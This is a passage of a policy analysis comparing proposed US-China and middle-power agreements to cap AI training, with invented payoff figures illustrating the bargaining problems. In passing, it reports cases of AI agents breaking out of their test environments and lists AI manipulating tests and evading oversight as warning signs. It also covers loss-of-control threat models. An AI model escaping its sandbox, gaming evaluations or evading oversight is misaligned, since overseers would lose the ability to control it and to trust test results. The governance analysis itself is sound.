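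Any agreement that lets chips accumulate makes a later race faster. Plan A therefore proposes building new data centres where their owners could easily lose them, with China's in Canada and the United States' in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each side would move to seize the other's chips, and the owner would destroy them first. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

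Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that exposed, valuable assets invite a first strike, or hasty destruction in a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the two economies may not depend equally on AI chips, so the less dependent country might gain from destroying everyone's chips.

The same critic finds no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company's early results in 2031 suggest that more investment might let it build AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi, and after they threaten and shout at each other, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, but that even this arrangement would improve on the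 present. Still, the parties would have to bargain like this over every worrying technique, whereas a fixed limit on compute would settle many cases in advance.

### Who would pay for a tie

Plan A offers China a good deal if China is losing the AI race. Chinese companies would get access to American research and time to catch up, and the United States could no longer widen its lead. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a case of the leading power restraining itself to get an agreement. He thinks Americans should accept the plan because their own AI might turn on them, and because a president who controlled superintelligence could end American democracy.

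Friedman thinks Plan A confuses "a shared interest with an incentive-compatible bargain". Washington would refuse to give Beijing the access and time that would attract it to a deal, and Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Better inspections can't fix this, because they can show whether a state is complying but can't show whether complying is in its interest.

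The strength of this objection depends on what each side expects from a race. In the earlier example, dominating the rival was worth 100, being dominated was worth −200, and a tie, where neither happened, was worth 0. If both governments think the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, a race is worth 40 to the United States and −140 to China. A tie would then leave the United States 40 worse off and China 140 better off, so China could in principle compensate the United States with concessions on trade or something else. But if China put its own chances at 60 per cent, it would expect a tie to leave it only 20 better off, so it would not be willing to concede enough to make up the American loss.

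Beijing may well be that confident. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that China trails by perhaps eight months in AI models but leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity. Chinese leaders might not believe they need one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid decline. Kokotajlo accepts that this would weaken China's reasons for a deal but says it would strengthen America's, since the side falling behind usually wants a deal more. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under foreign inspection.

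Beijing also has historical reasons for suspicion. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the columnist recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow spent more than a decade building nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development unless both countries slow down. The most obvious way to do that is to restrict China's supply of advanced chips.

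The threat could work by making a race look worse to Beijing. In the same example, if throttling would cut China's chance of winning from 50 to 30 per cent, its expected result from racing would fall from −50 to −110. But America's chance would rise from 50 to 70 per cent and its expected result from −50 to 10, so Washington would now rather race than accept a tie. The remedy therefore works only if the American government wants to slow down for some other reason. Salib begins with one such reason, the cases in which AI agents broke out of their test environments.

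China must also believe that signing would end the throttling. Washington tightened its chip controls in November without offering to trade them for a slowdown, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes Washington as still undecided about whether to bargain over the controls or enforce them strictly. China has no reason to make concessions over a control that Washington would keep anyway.

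Kokotajlo now suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that much of China's progress builds on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. The United States would therefore give up less of its lead by moving first, although China could still close the gap if the pause lasted.

### Four risks and a set of reports

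The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, names four extreme risks in its compact of July 2026 and avoids the question of who wins. GCSP lists the risks as cyberattacks on infrastructure or nuclear command systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and autonomous systems that their operators can't reliably control. GCSP calls the last the most debated.

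The compact would have developers test frontier models before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours. Governments would give extra scrutiny to models trained with 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, but the compact does not appear to cap training. Many of these measures already exist in some form. New York's law requires reporting within about 72 hours, the United States has voluntary testing before release, and the Shanghai AI Lab has a framework for testing extreme risks. Both powers could probably sign without changing much, apart from sharing more information about accidents.

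Manipulation is the one danger the two governments would define differently. Beijing might count foreign reporting on its politics, and Washington might count Chinese state media. A limit on training would do little to settle that disagreement, since propaganda doesn't require the largest models.

### A pact that waits for warning signs

Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she leaves out disputes over censorship, surveillance and military AI, on which she thinks the two countries won't agree soon. She thinks neither country benefits from AI that copies itself, speeds up the development of its successors, evades oversight or enables a biological or cyber catastrophe.

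She proposes that they agree in advance on early warning signs. These could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, cleverer attempts to manipulate tests, sharp gains in biological or hacking ability, unusual increases in computing, and methods that make it harder for humans to see what a system is doing. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was arriving faster than the safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before it arrived. Perfect verification is impossible, so she aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying makes sense.

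An agreement of this kind can bring together governments that disagree about the risk. Suppose a cap would make each government lose AI benefits worth 100. Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the signs triggering the cap will appear, and Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance. Their expected losses are 10 and 30, so both might sign even though neither would accept a loss of 100 today. A government that completely doubted the risk could sign with almost no expected loss.

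Once the signs appear, states would again face the full sacrifice of stopping. By then one side may be close to a decisive advantage, when it would be least willing to stop. Companies would also have a reason not to look for the signs, or not to report them.

The two sides might also disagree about whether the signs had appeared. Each could have cited Google's statements in October and November about whether AI was speeding up its research. The computing used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so negotiators would have to say how much growth counts as unusual. If they chose a number, it would be something like a training cap.

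In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a launch. Deterrence would be much weaker if the only signal were a consensus among experts known for disagreeing. A dramatic accident would be a clearer signal. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes a slowdown that begins after such a "warning shot". But governments can't count on a survivable accident that is alarming enough to make them act.

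Scher and colleagues oppose waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. They also argue, as Barnett does, that a dangerous model is much harder to contain once it exists. By then, there will be more chips and perhaps secret state facilities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges that governments may prefer to begin with steps that only keep a later shutdown possible, but advises against this because the situation may not become clearer in time.

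A conditional treaty could meet part of this objection by making only the cap conditional. Governments would register their chips and admit inspectors from the start, and the cap would take effect when the agreed signs appeared. Otherwise they would spend the first months of an emergency looking for data centres. But early registration and inspection would require both sides to accept much of the intrusion before either was sure there was a danger, so a sceptic could no longer sign while giving up almost nothing.

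### Whether any country gains from superintelligence

Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that governments need no such trigger. He runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which does nothing until a human uses it, a superintelligence would pursue its own aims, he argues, and could overpower the security forces of the state that built it. He concludes that no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", building one.

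On this view, the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then organise an international prohibition. Members would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Miotti thinks they could monitor compliance because few companies make advanced AI chips and the machines that print them.

If he is right, a state gains nothing by winning, and the conflict of interest that makes a cap so hard to negotiate mostly disappears. But the argument assumes that nobody could control a superintelligence. Miotti notes that Amodei has put developers' understanding of what happens inside their models at about 3 per cent. This is good evidence that they couldn't control one today, but not that a country with several years to work on the problem would fail. A government that trusted its engineers could still expect to gain by winning. Miotti replies that even if one scientist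 found a solution, another company or country could rush ahead without it. That is a reason for common rules, but it implies that the careful country might have gained.

A government could also accept his argument completely and still want to train larger models. Nobody knows how much training it would take to produce a superintelligence, and every model short of that is useful. If a government values each tenfold increase in training compute at 30 points, and counts producing a superintelligence as a loss of 1,000, it will take the next step whenever it thinks the chance of producing one is below 3 per cent. A government that values each step at 60 will accept a chance of up to 6 per cent. Both agree that superintelligence would be a disaster, but they would stop at different levels of compute, and neither would want to stop first.

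Even if Miotti is right about control, the two governments could share a fear of superintelligence and still stop at different points. This is the strongest argument against relying on common interest alone. It also explains why a ban on superintelligence needs a limit set well below it. Scher and colleagues propose such a limit, but it would require both governments to give up models that both might think are safe.

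### Breadth of support and strength of the limit

| Proposal | Danger named | Limit on training | The United States gives up | China gives up | Reason to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Human extinction | 10^24 FLOP, plus research limits | Its lead | Its chance to overtake | Survival |
| AI Futures Project | Mainly loss of control and concentrated power | A temporary halt, then a shared ceiling | Its lead and its companies' secrets | Secrecy and the freedom to race | A tie for China, more safety for both |
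| GCSP on the compact | Four extreme risks | None | Some secrecy | Some secrecy | Fears they already share |
| Wagman | Loss of control, biological and cyber catastrophe | A slowdown if warning signs appear | Speed, but only then | Speed, but only then | Low cost today |
| Salib | AI advancing too fast to control | A slower pace for both | Speed and its threat | Speed | Relief from throttling |
| Miotti | Superintelligence | A ban on building it | A possible route to dominance | The same | Nobody could control it |

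The compact would be the easiest to sign and would restrain training the least. This is roughly to be expected, since a government will give up only as much as it thinks the danger warrants, and most narrow dangers have less drastic remedies than a cap. The risk of extinction would justify almost any limit, but only to a government that believes the risk is real. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as focused on adoption and state control, which does not suggest that they believe this.

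The strength of an agreement depends on whichever government is less worried. Naming several dangers can help if the two governments worry about different ones. The invented numbers below show how much each would sacrifice to remove a danger that no cheaper measure could deal with:

| Danger | Washington | Beijing | The most both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists with AI-designed weapons | 4 | 3 | 3 |
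| Loss of control | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Domination by the other side | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| All three | 39 | 53 | 39 |

Together the three dangers support a sacrifice of 39, though none alone supports more than 10. The total reaches 39 only if the same limit removes all three. If a training cap left the United States with most of the world's chips, Beijing would still fear domination, its total would drop to 13, and the agreement could require no more than that. Adding a danger that the cap doesn't address brings in supporters but doesn't increase what states will sacrifice for the cap.

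It can also bring in supporters who want a different limit. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, which josefely cites, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. People give many reasons for wanting a slowdown, including electricity use, lost jobs and the political power of the rich. Someone worried about electricity or jobs would want limits on running AI models, but the draft by Scher and colleagues largely doesn't restrict that. If a treaty listed all these aims, each side could cite one to justify raising the cap and another to justify lowering it.

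Scher and colleagues handle this fairly well. They name one danger and one set of numbers in their text, but point out that people who don't fear an AI takeover may support a halt for other reasons, such as unemployment or war. Negotiators of a milder cap could do the same by tying any revision of the treaty to a single danger and letting each government make its own case at home.

Friedman prefers to start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Scher and colleagues also describe reaching their full agreement in stages. A narrow pact would help prepare for a cap mainly if inspectors learned from it how to find and count chips. They wouldn't learn that from companies' incident reports, but they might from Wagman's pact, because one of her warning signs is a jump in computing, which someone would have to measure.

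## What middle powers want capped

Most of the draft agreements are bargains between the United States and China, but other countries would have to live under them too. A middle power is a state with economic or diplomatic weight that doesn't train the most advanced AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such states have to govern models built abroad by companies they cannot license or tax. France and Canada count as middle powers under the paper's definition because Mistral and Cohere appear to train their models with less than 10^26 operations.

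### A race with no prize

A training cap would forbid almost nothing that a middle power's own companies were about to do. The main loss would be the better models that foreign companies would otherwise have built. In a race, a middle power would end up behind whichever state won and would face the same risk of catastrophe as everyone else.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a middle power rates the harm of a catastrophe at 1,000, of living under a dominant state at 100, and of losing access under a cap at 40. If the race has a 3 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and otherwise ends with one state dominant, its expected harm to the middle power is 30 + 97 = 127. The middle power would therefore want a cap at this level of risk, which leaves the two racers in a prisoner's dilemma. It would want one even with no risk of catastrophe, because the expected harm from the race would still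 be 100.

An American ally might disagree. If it would lose only 10 from American dominance, and the United States had an 80 per cent chance of winning, its average loss from dominance would fall to 28. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would bring its average loss from the race to about 38, so it would prefer the race to a cap, under which it would lose 40.

In June 2026, US allies had reason to reconsider how much they trusted Washington. Anthropic had just extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that less than two weeks later, the US government made the company cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Washington later reversed the order.

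Winter-Levy thinks a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. When progress is fast and the gap is large, Washington has the means and the motive to keep the best models from foreigners. A cap would slow the frontier and let cheaper models catch up. It would also forbid the models that foreigners would be least likely to get, so middle powers may lose less access than they fear.

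### Dominance is worse, but misuse is nearer

Superintelligence and automated AI research should worry middle powers most, because they have little hope of building either first. No coalition of them could match American technology investment. According to figures cited by Brookings, private investment in American AI approached $286 billion in 2025, and five American technology companies were expected to invest more than $700 billion in capital projects in 2026.

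Middle powers might not know that a rival had automated its research, since companies often keep their most capable models unreleased. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) calls for Canada and the EU to jointly demand information about such models. Bello also objects to Washington's campaign to get its partners to call all AI "super intelligence", because the term could then no longer mark the point where stricter checks begin.

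Fear of dominance doesn't always lead to support for limits. Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI", including between a few countries and everyone else (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). He wants more open-source AI, which would spread power but also make misuse harder to prevent.

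Misuse is a nearer danger than a superintelligence that turns on humanity, and the former British foreign secretary William Hague (2026) ranked it higher in *The Future of Multilateralism*. Countries with few security specialists are easy targets for criminals with open-weight models, and a cap on future training wouldn't remove the models already available.

Smaller wars could make misuse worse. Kempkey and colleagues argue that fighters learn things in war that they can't get from an AI model, such as how to evade countermeasures under real conditions. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and Ukrainian investigators have looked into reports that cartel members joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. The attacks were already rising before those reports, and so far human skill has spread rather than knowledge of AI.

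A small war could also draw in the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues estimate the risk of a great-power war by multiplying the rate of small wars by the chance that great powers get involved on opposing sides, the chance of escalation, and the chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail. If AI left leaders less time to decide, and those efforts succeeded 80 per cent of the time instead of 90, the risk would double. A training cap would be very unlikely to last through a war between the United States and China.

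Kempkey and colleagues add, more speculatively, that countries at war may deploy poorly tested AI or let it replace missing officials. They judge the direction of these effects but not their size, and these effects depend on smaller states getting highly capable AI. A cap would help by delaying their access. However, a government already fighting for survival would probably want the best model it could get.

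### Tests and access rather than limits

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Norway and Finland led the effort. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed by text message within ten minutes (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). He has also proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

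The signatories, who include the leaders of Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and every region to have access to scientific expertise. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is the closest they come to a limit on training, but it would require governments to meet without requiring companies to stop. In response, the Future of Life Institute went further and demanded immediate limits on recursive self-improvement (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*).

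The original signatories didn't include France, Britain, India, Brazil, Japan or South Korea. On 9 November, France and five other governments signed a separate declaration with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) promises a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, covering misuse and loss of control.

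Britain has more reason than most to avoid offending either the United States or China. It has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, and maintains channels to both Washington and Beijing, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help middle powers cooperate.

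India puts more emphasis on access. At a 2025 Security Council debate, its representative, George, called for standards that address risks but also promote innovation and make AI's benefits accessible to all (*UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, 2025). Brazil's position is mainly visible in its domestic law. GCSP lists Brazil among countries that have passed AI laws, though a month later Schwab and colleagues described it as still legislating. The Emirati company G42 has a framework that increases scrutiny as a model's capabilities cross set thresholds.

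| State or group | Main requests or measures | Closest thing to a limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| September signatories | Testing, incident reports, shared expertise | A meeting when models cross thresholds |
| European Union | Risk management by developers | Extra duties above 10^25 FLOP |
| France | Common rules made through the UN | Progress no faster than people can control |
| United Kingdom | Open companies, readiness for accidents | None known |
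| South Korea | Risk management and user protection | Extra duties above 10^26 FLOP |
| India | Growth, standards and access | None known |
| Brazil | A domestic AI law | None known |
| United Arab Emirates | Testing and shared expertise | More scrutiny of more capable models |

Few of these countries have strict AI rules even at home. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in 20 jurisdictions were in binding law, and that only the EU obliges developers to evaluate their models. Most prohibitions cover what people do with AI, so regulators have to wait for someone to do harm. Prohibitions on what a system can do are about a quarter as common. A training cap would apply earlier than either and be a new kind of rule for nearly all these governments.

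The EU has the strongest law but has been easing it. It has deferred the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Brookings. Those duties mostly concern how people use AI rather than how companies train it, but the delay suggests that European governments worry about the cost of regulation too.

### The United Nations

A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, while seven developed countries belonged to all of them (UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*). The UN responded with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. The day before their launch in September 2025, the United States declared that it opposed all multilateral AI governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

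A year later, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 General Assembly statements, compared with five delegations four years earlier. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) also describes the Security Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the scientific panel had just warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and that Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing".

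The French foreign minister told the Council that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control them. Taken literally, this would limit the speed of AI development, but the statement includes no numerical limit. The American representative replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause (Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

Costa Rica has suggested a smaller project for the Global Dialogue, in which countries would agree by 2027 on common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. This would not limit anyone's training, but governments that later wanted a cap would at least agree on what its terms meant.

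### Russia

Russia is a separate case from the middle powers. It has no leading AI company, so a cap would do it little harm, and its standing as a great power depends on nuclear weapons. If an American superintelligence could find every Russian submarine and mobile launcher, Russia would lose more than any other country outside the race, except perhaps a target of invasion. It should therefore want both leaders capped.

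Russia's diplomats have resisted the institutions that could do this. In 2023 Russia questioned whether the Security Council should discuss AI, as Nichols reported for Reuters. At the September 2026 meeting its deputy ambassador said that humans must control AI, but that each state should choose its own controls and that international dialogue must proceed by consensus. Under those terms, Russia could block any rule it disliked, and foreign inspectors would have no right to enter its data centres.

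An agreement would still need to account for chips in Russia. Kempkey and colleagues write that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. American negotiators would worry that China could hide a training run on Russian territory, even if no Russian company could afford one.

### Whether a cap would protect the leaders

Some middle powers could reject a cap for the same reason critics object to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep nuclear weapons but denied them to others. A uniform cap would be fairer in one respect, because OpenAI and Mistral would face the same limit, and Mistral could keep scaling up its training until it reached that limit.

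The rules for running the cap matter more to middle powers than the number it is set at. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve even fairly small training runs, so a French or Indian company would need both powers' permission to build a model weaker than many already on sale. The United States would also keep most of the world's AI chips. Middle powers could accept the same cap much more readily if they had seats on the council that ran it and a say in who got chips.

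### Whether their levers would work

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have the most leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory used with them. Winter-Levy considers such chokepoints valuable in almost every future. Stopping sales of the machines would take years to have much effect, because existing factories would keep running. Stopping sales of memory would disrupt the supply of new AI chips much sooner. Chips already in American data centres would keep working in either case.

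These levers would put less pressure on Beijing, because the United States and its allies have already used them against China. ASML has never been allowed to sell China its most advanced machines, so the Dutch government can't threaten to cut off the supply. A new embargo would therefore fall mainly on the United States, which would call it a gift to China. Middle powers might have more influence over Beijing if they offered to relax controls in return for a cap, but Washington would have to agree.

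Washington could also press coalition members one at a time. Suppose an embargo has a 40 per cent chance of winning a cap worth 30 to each member, and American retaliation leaves each of them 10 worse off. Each member expects to gain 2 by taking part. If Washington offers the Netherlands guaranteed access worth 5 to leave, and the embargo can't work without the Dutch, they do better to accept. The other members then suffer the retaliation without getting the cap. A penalty of more than 3 for leaving would keep the Netherlands in, but its partners would have to be willing to impose it.

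Market access is a weaker source of influence. *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, from ICT4Peace, suggests that states which only buy AI can influence it through demand. But Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that companies can sell the same model everywhere and just add paperwork for Europe. Other researchers reply that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, which a company is unlikely to want to redo for each market. Even a complete ban on sales wouldn't stop a company from training a model for its own research or for an army.

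A country that hosts data centres can inspect them or cut their power, which gives Gulf states some influence as they build more. That influence is limited because most American computing is in the United States. UN votes give middle powers even less influence, because the General Assembly can't compel anyone to stop training, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution.

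Middle powers also have to choose what to use their leverage for. Forethought, a research group, proposes that they supply the United States with chips and support in return for guaranteed access to the best American models, and turn to China if Washington refuses. They could also demand a pause, but the group thinks Washington might refuse if it believed the risk of losing control of AI was low. A country with guaranteed access would also have more to lose from a cap, so using its leverage this way could lead it to support the AI race.

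These levers probably couldn't stop a superpower that believed it was close to dominance, but they might persuade an undecided one to accept a cap, particularly if the cap also ended a costly dispute over supplies.

### Coalitions against superintelligence

MIRI argues that a ban on superintelligence could work even if some countries stayed out, provided its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing. That would be much easier if the United States joined. A more ambitious plan starts with middle powers alone. Members would accept inspections, stop selling AI hardware to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. Penalties would rise with the danger of an outsider's research, up to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right to attack in self-defence.

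The plan would take effect once its members had 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The countries behind the September call, counting the whole EU, have roughly a quarter of the world's GDP but less than a tenth of its population. With India they would pass both thresholds. But India has shown more interest in access than in restraint, so the coalition would probably have to offer it something to join.

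Existing proposals for joint action are much milder. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) describes a campaign for a charter between Canada and the EU on democratic independence and essential technologies. Hague warns that agreements on military technology do harm unless they include tough inspections, because honest states limit themselves while others cheat. A coalition without either superpower could inspect only its own members, which are not the states close to superintelligence.

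### Sharing benefits and vetoes

Benefit-sharing would compensate middle powers for accepting a cap. Members might get guaranteed use of the best permitted models, chips for their hospitals and universities, or a share of new medicines. Guaranteed access would also address the complaint that a cap locks in inequality, since poorer countries could catch up in using AI even if nobody trained larger models.

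The objection to sharing strong models is that it spreads the danger. A country with only remote access depends on the supplier, as allies discovered in June, while one that holds the weights is independent but may have them stolen. If each holder independently had a 2 per cent chance of a leak each year, five holders would have a 10 per cent chance of at least one leak in a year, and twenty would have a 33 per cent chance. For models that could help cause a pandemic, sharing the medicines would be safer than sharing the weights. Models below that level could go to many more countries.

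A shared veto would give middle powers some control. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it did next. Two rival blocs could each build one such processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Countries in neither bloc could then trust the system as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. Changing the rules on the chips could require several states to consent.

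Such a veto would stop Washington and Beijing from quietly raising the cap for themselves. But it could also stop them from lowering it, which they would need to do as algorithms improved. If ten states had a veto and each had a 5 per cent chance of using it against a necessary reduction, the reduction would pass only 60 per cent of the time. The parties could avoid this by making the cap fall automatically unless every veto-holder agreed to keep it where it was. Middle powers would still have a veto over relaxing the limit.
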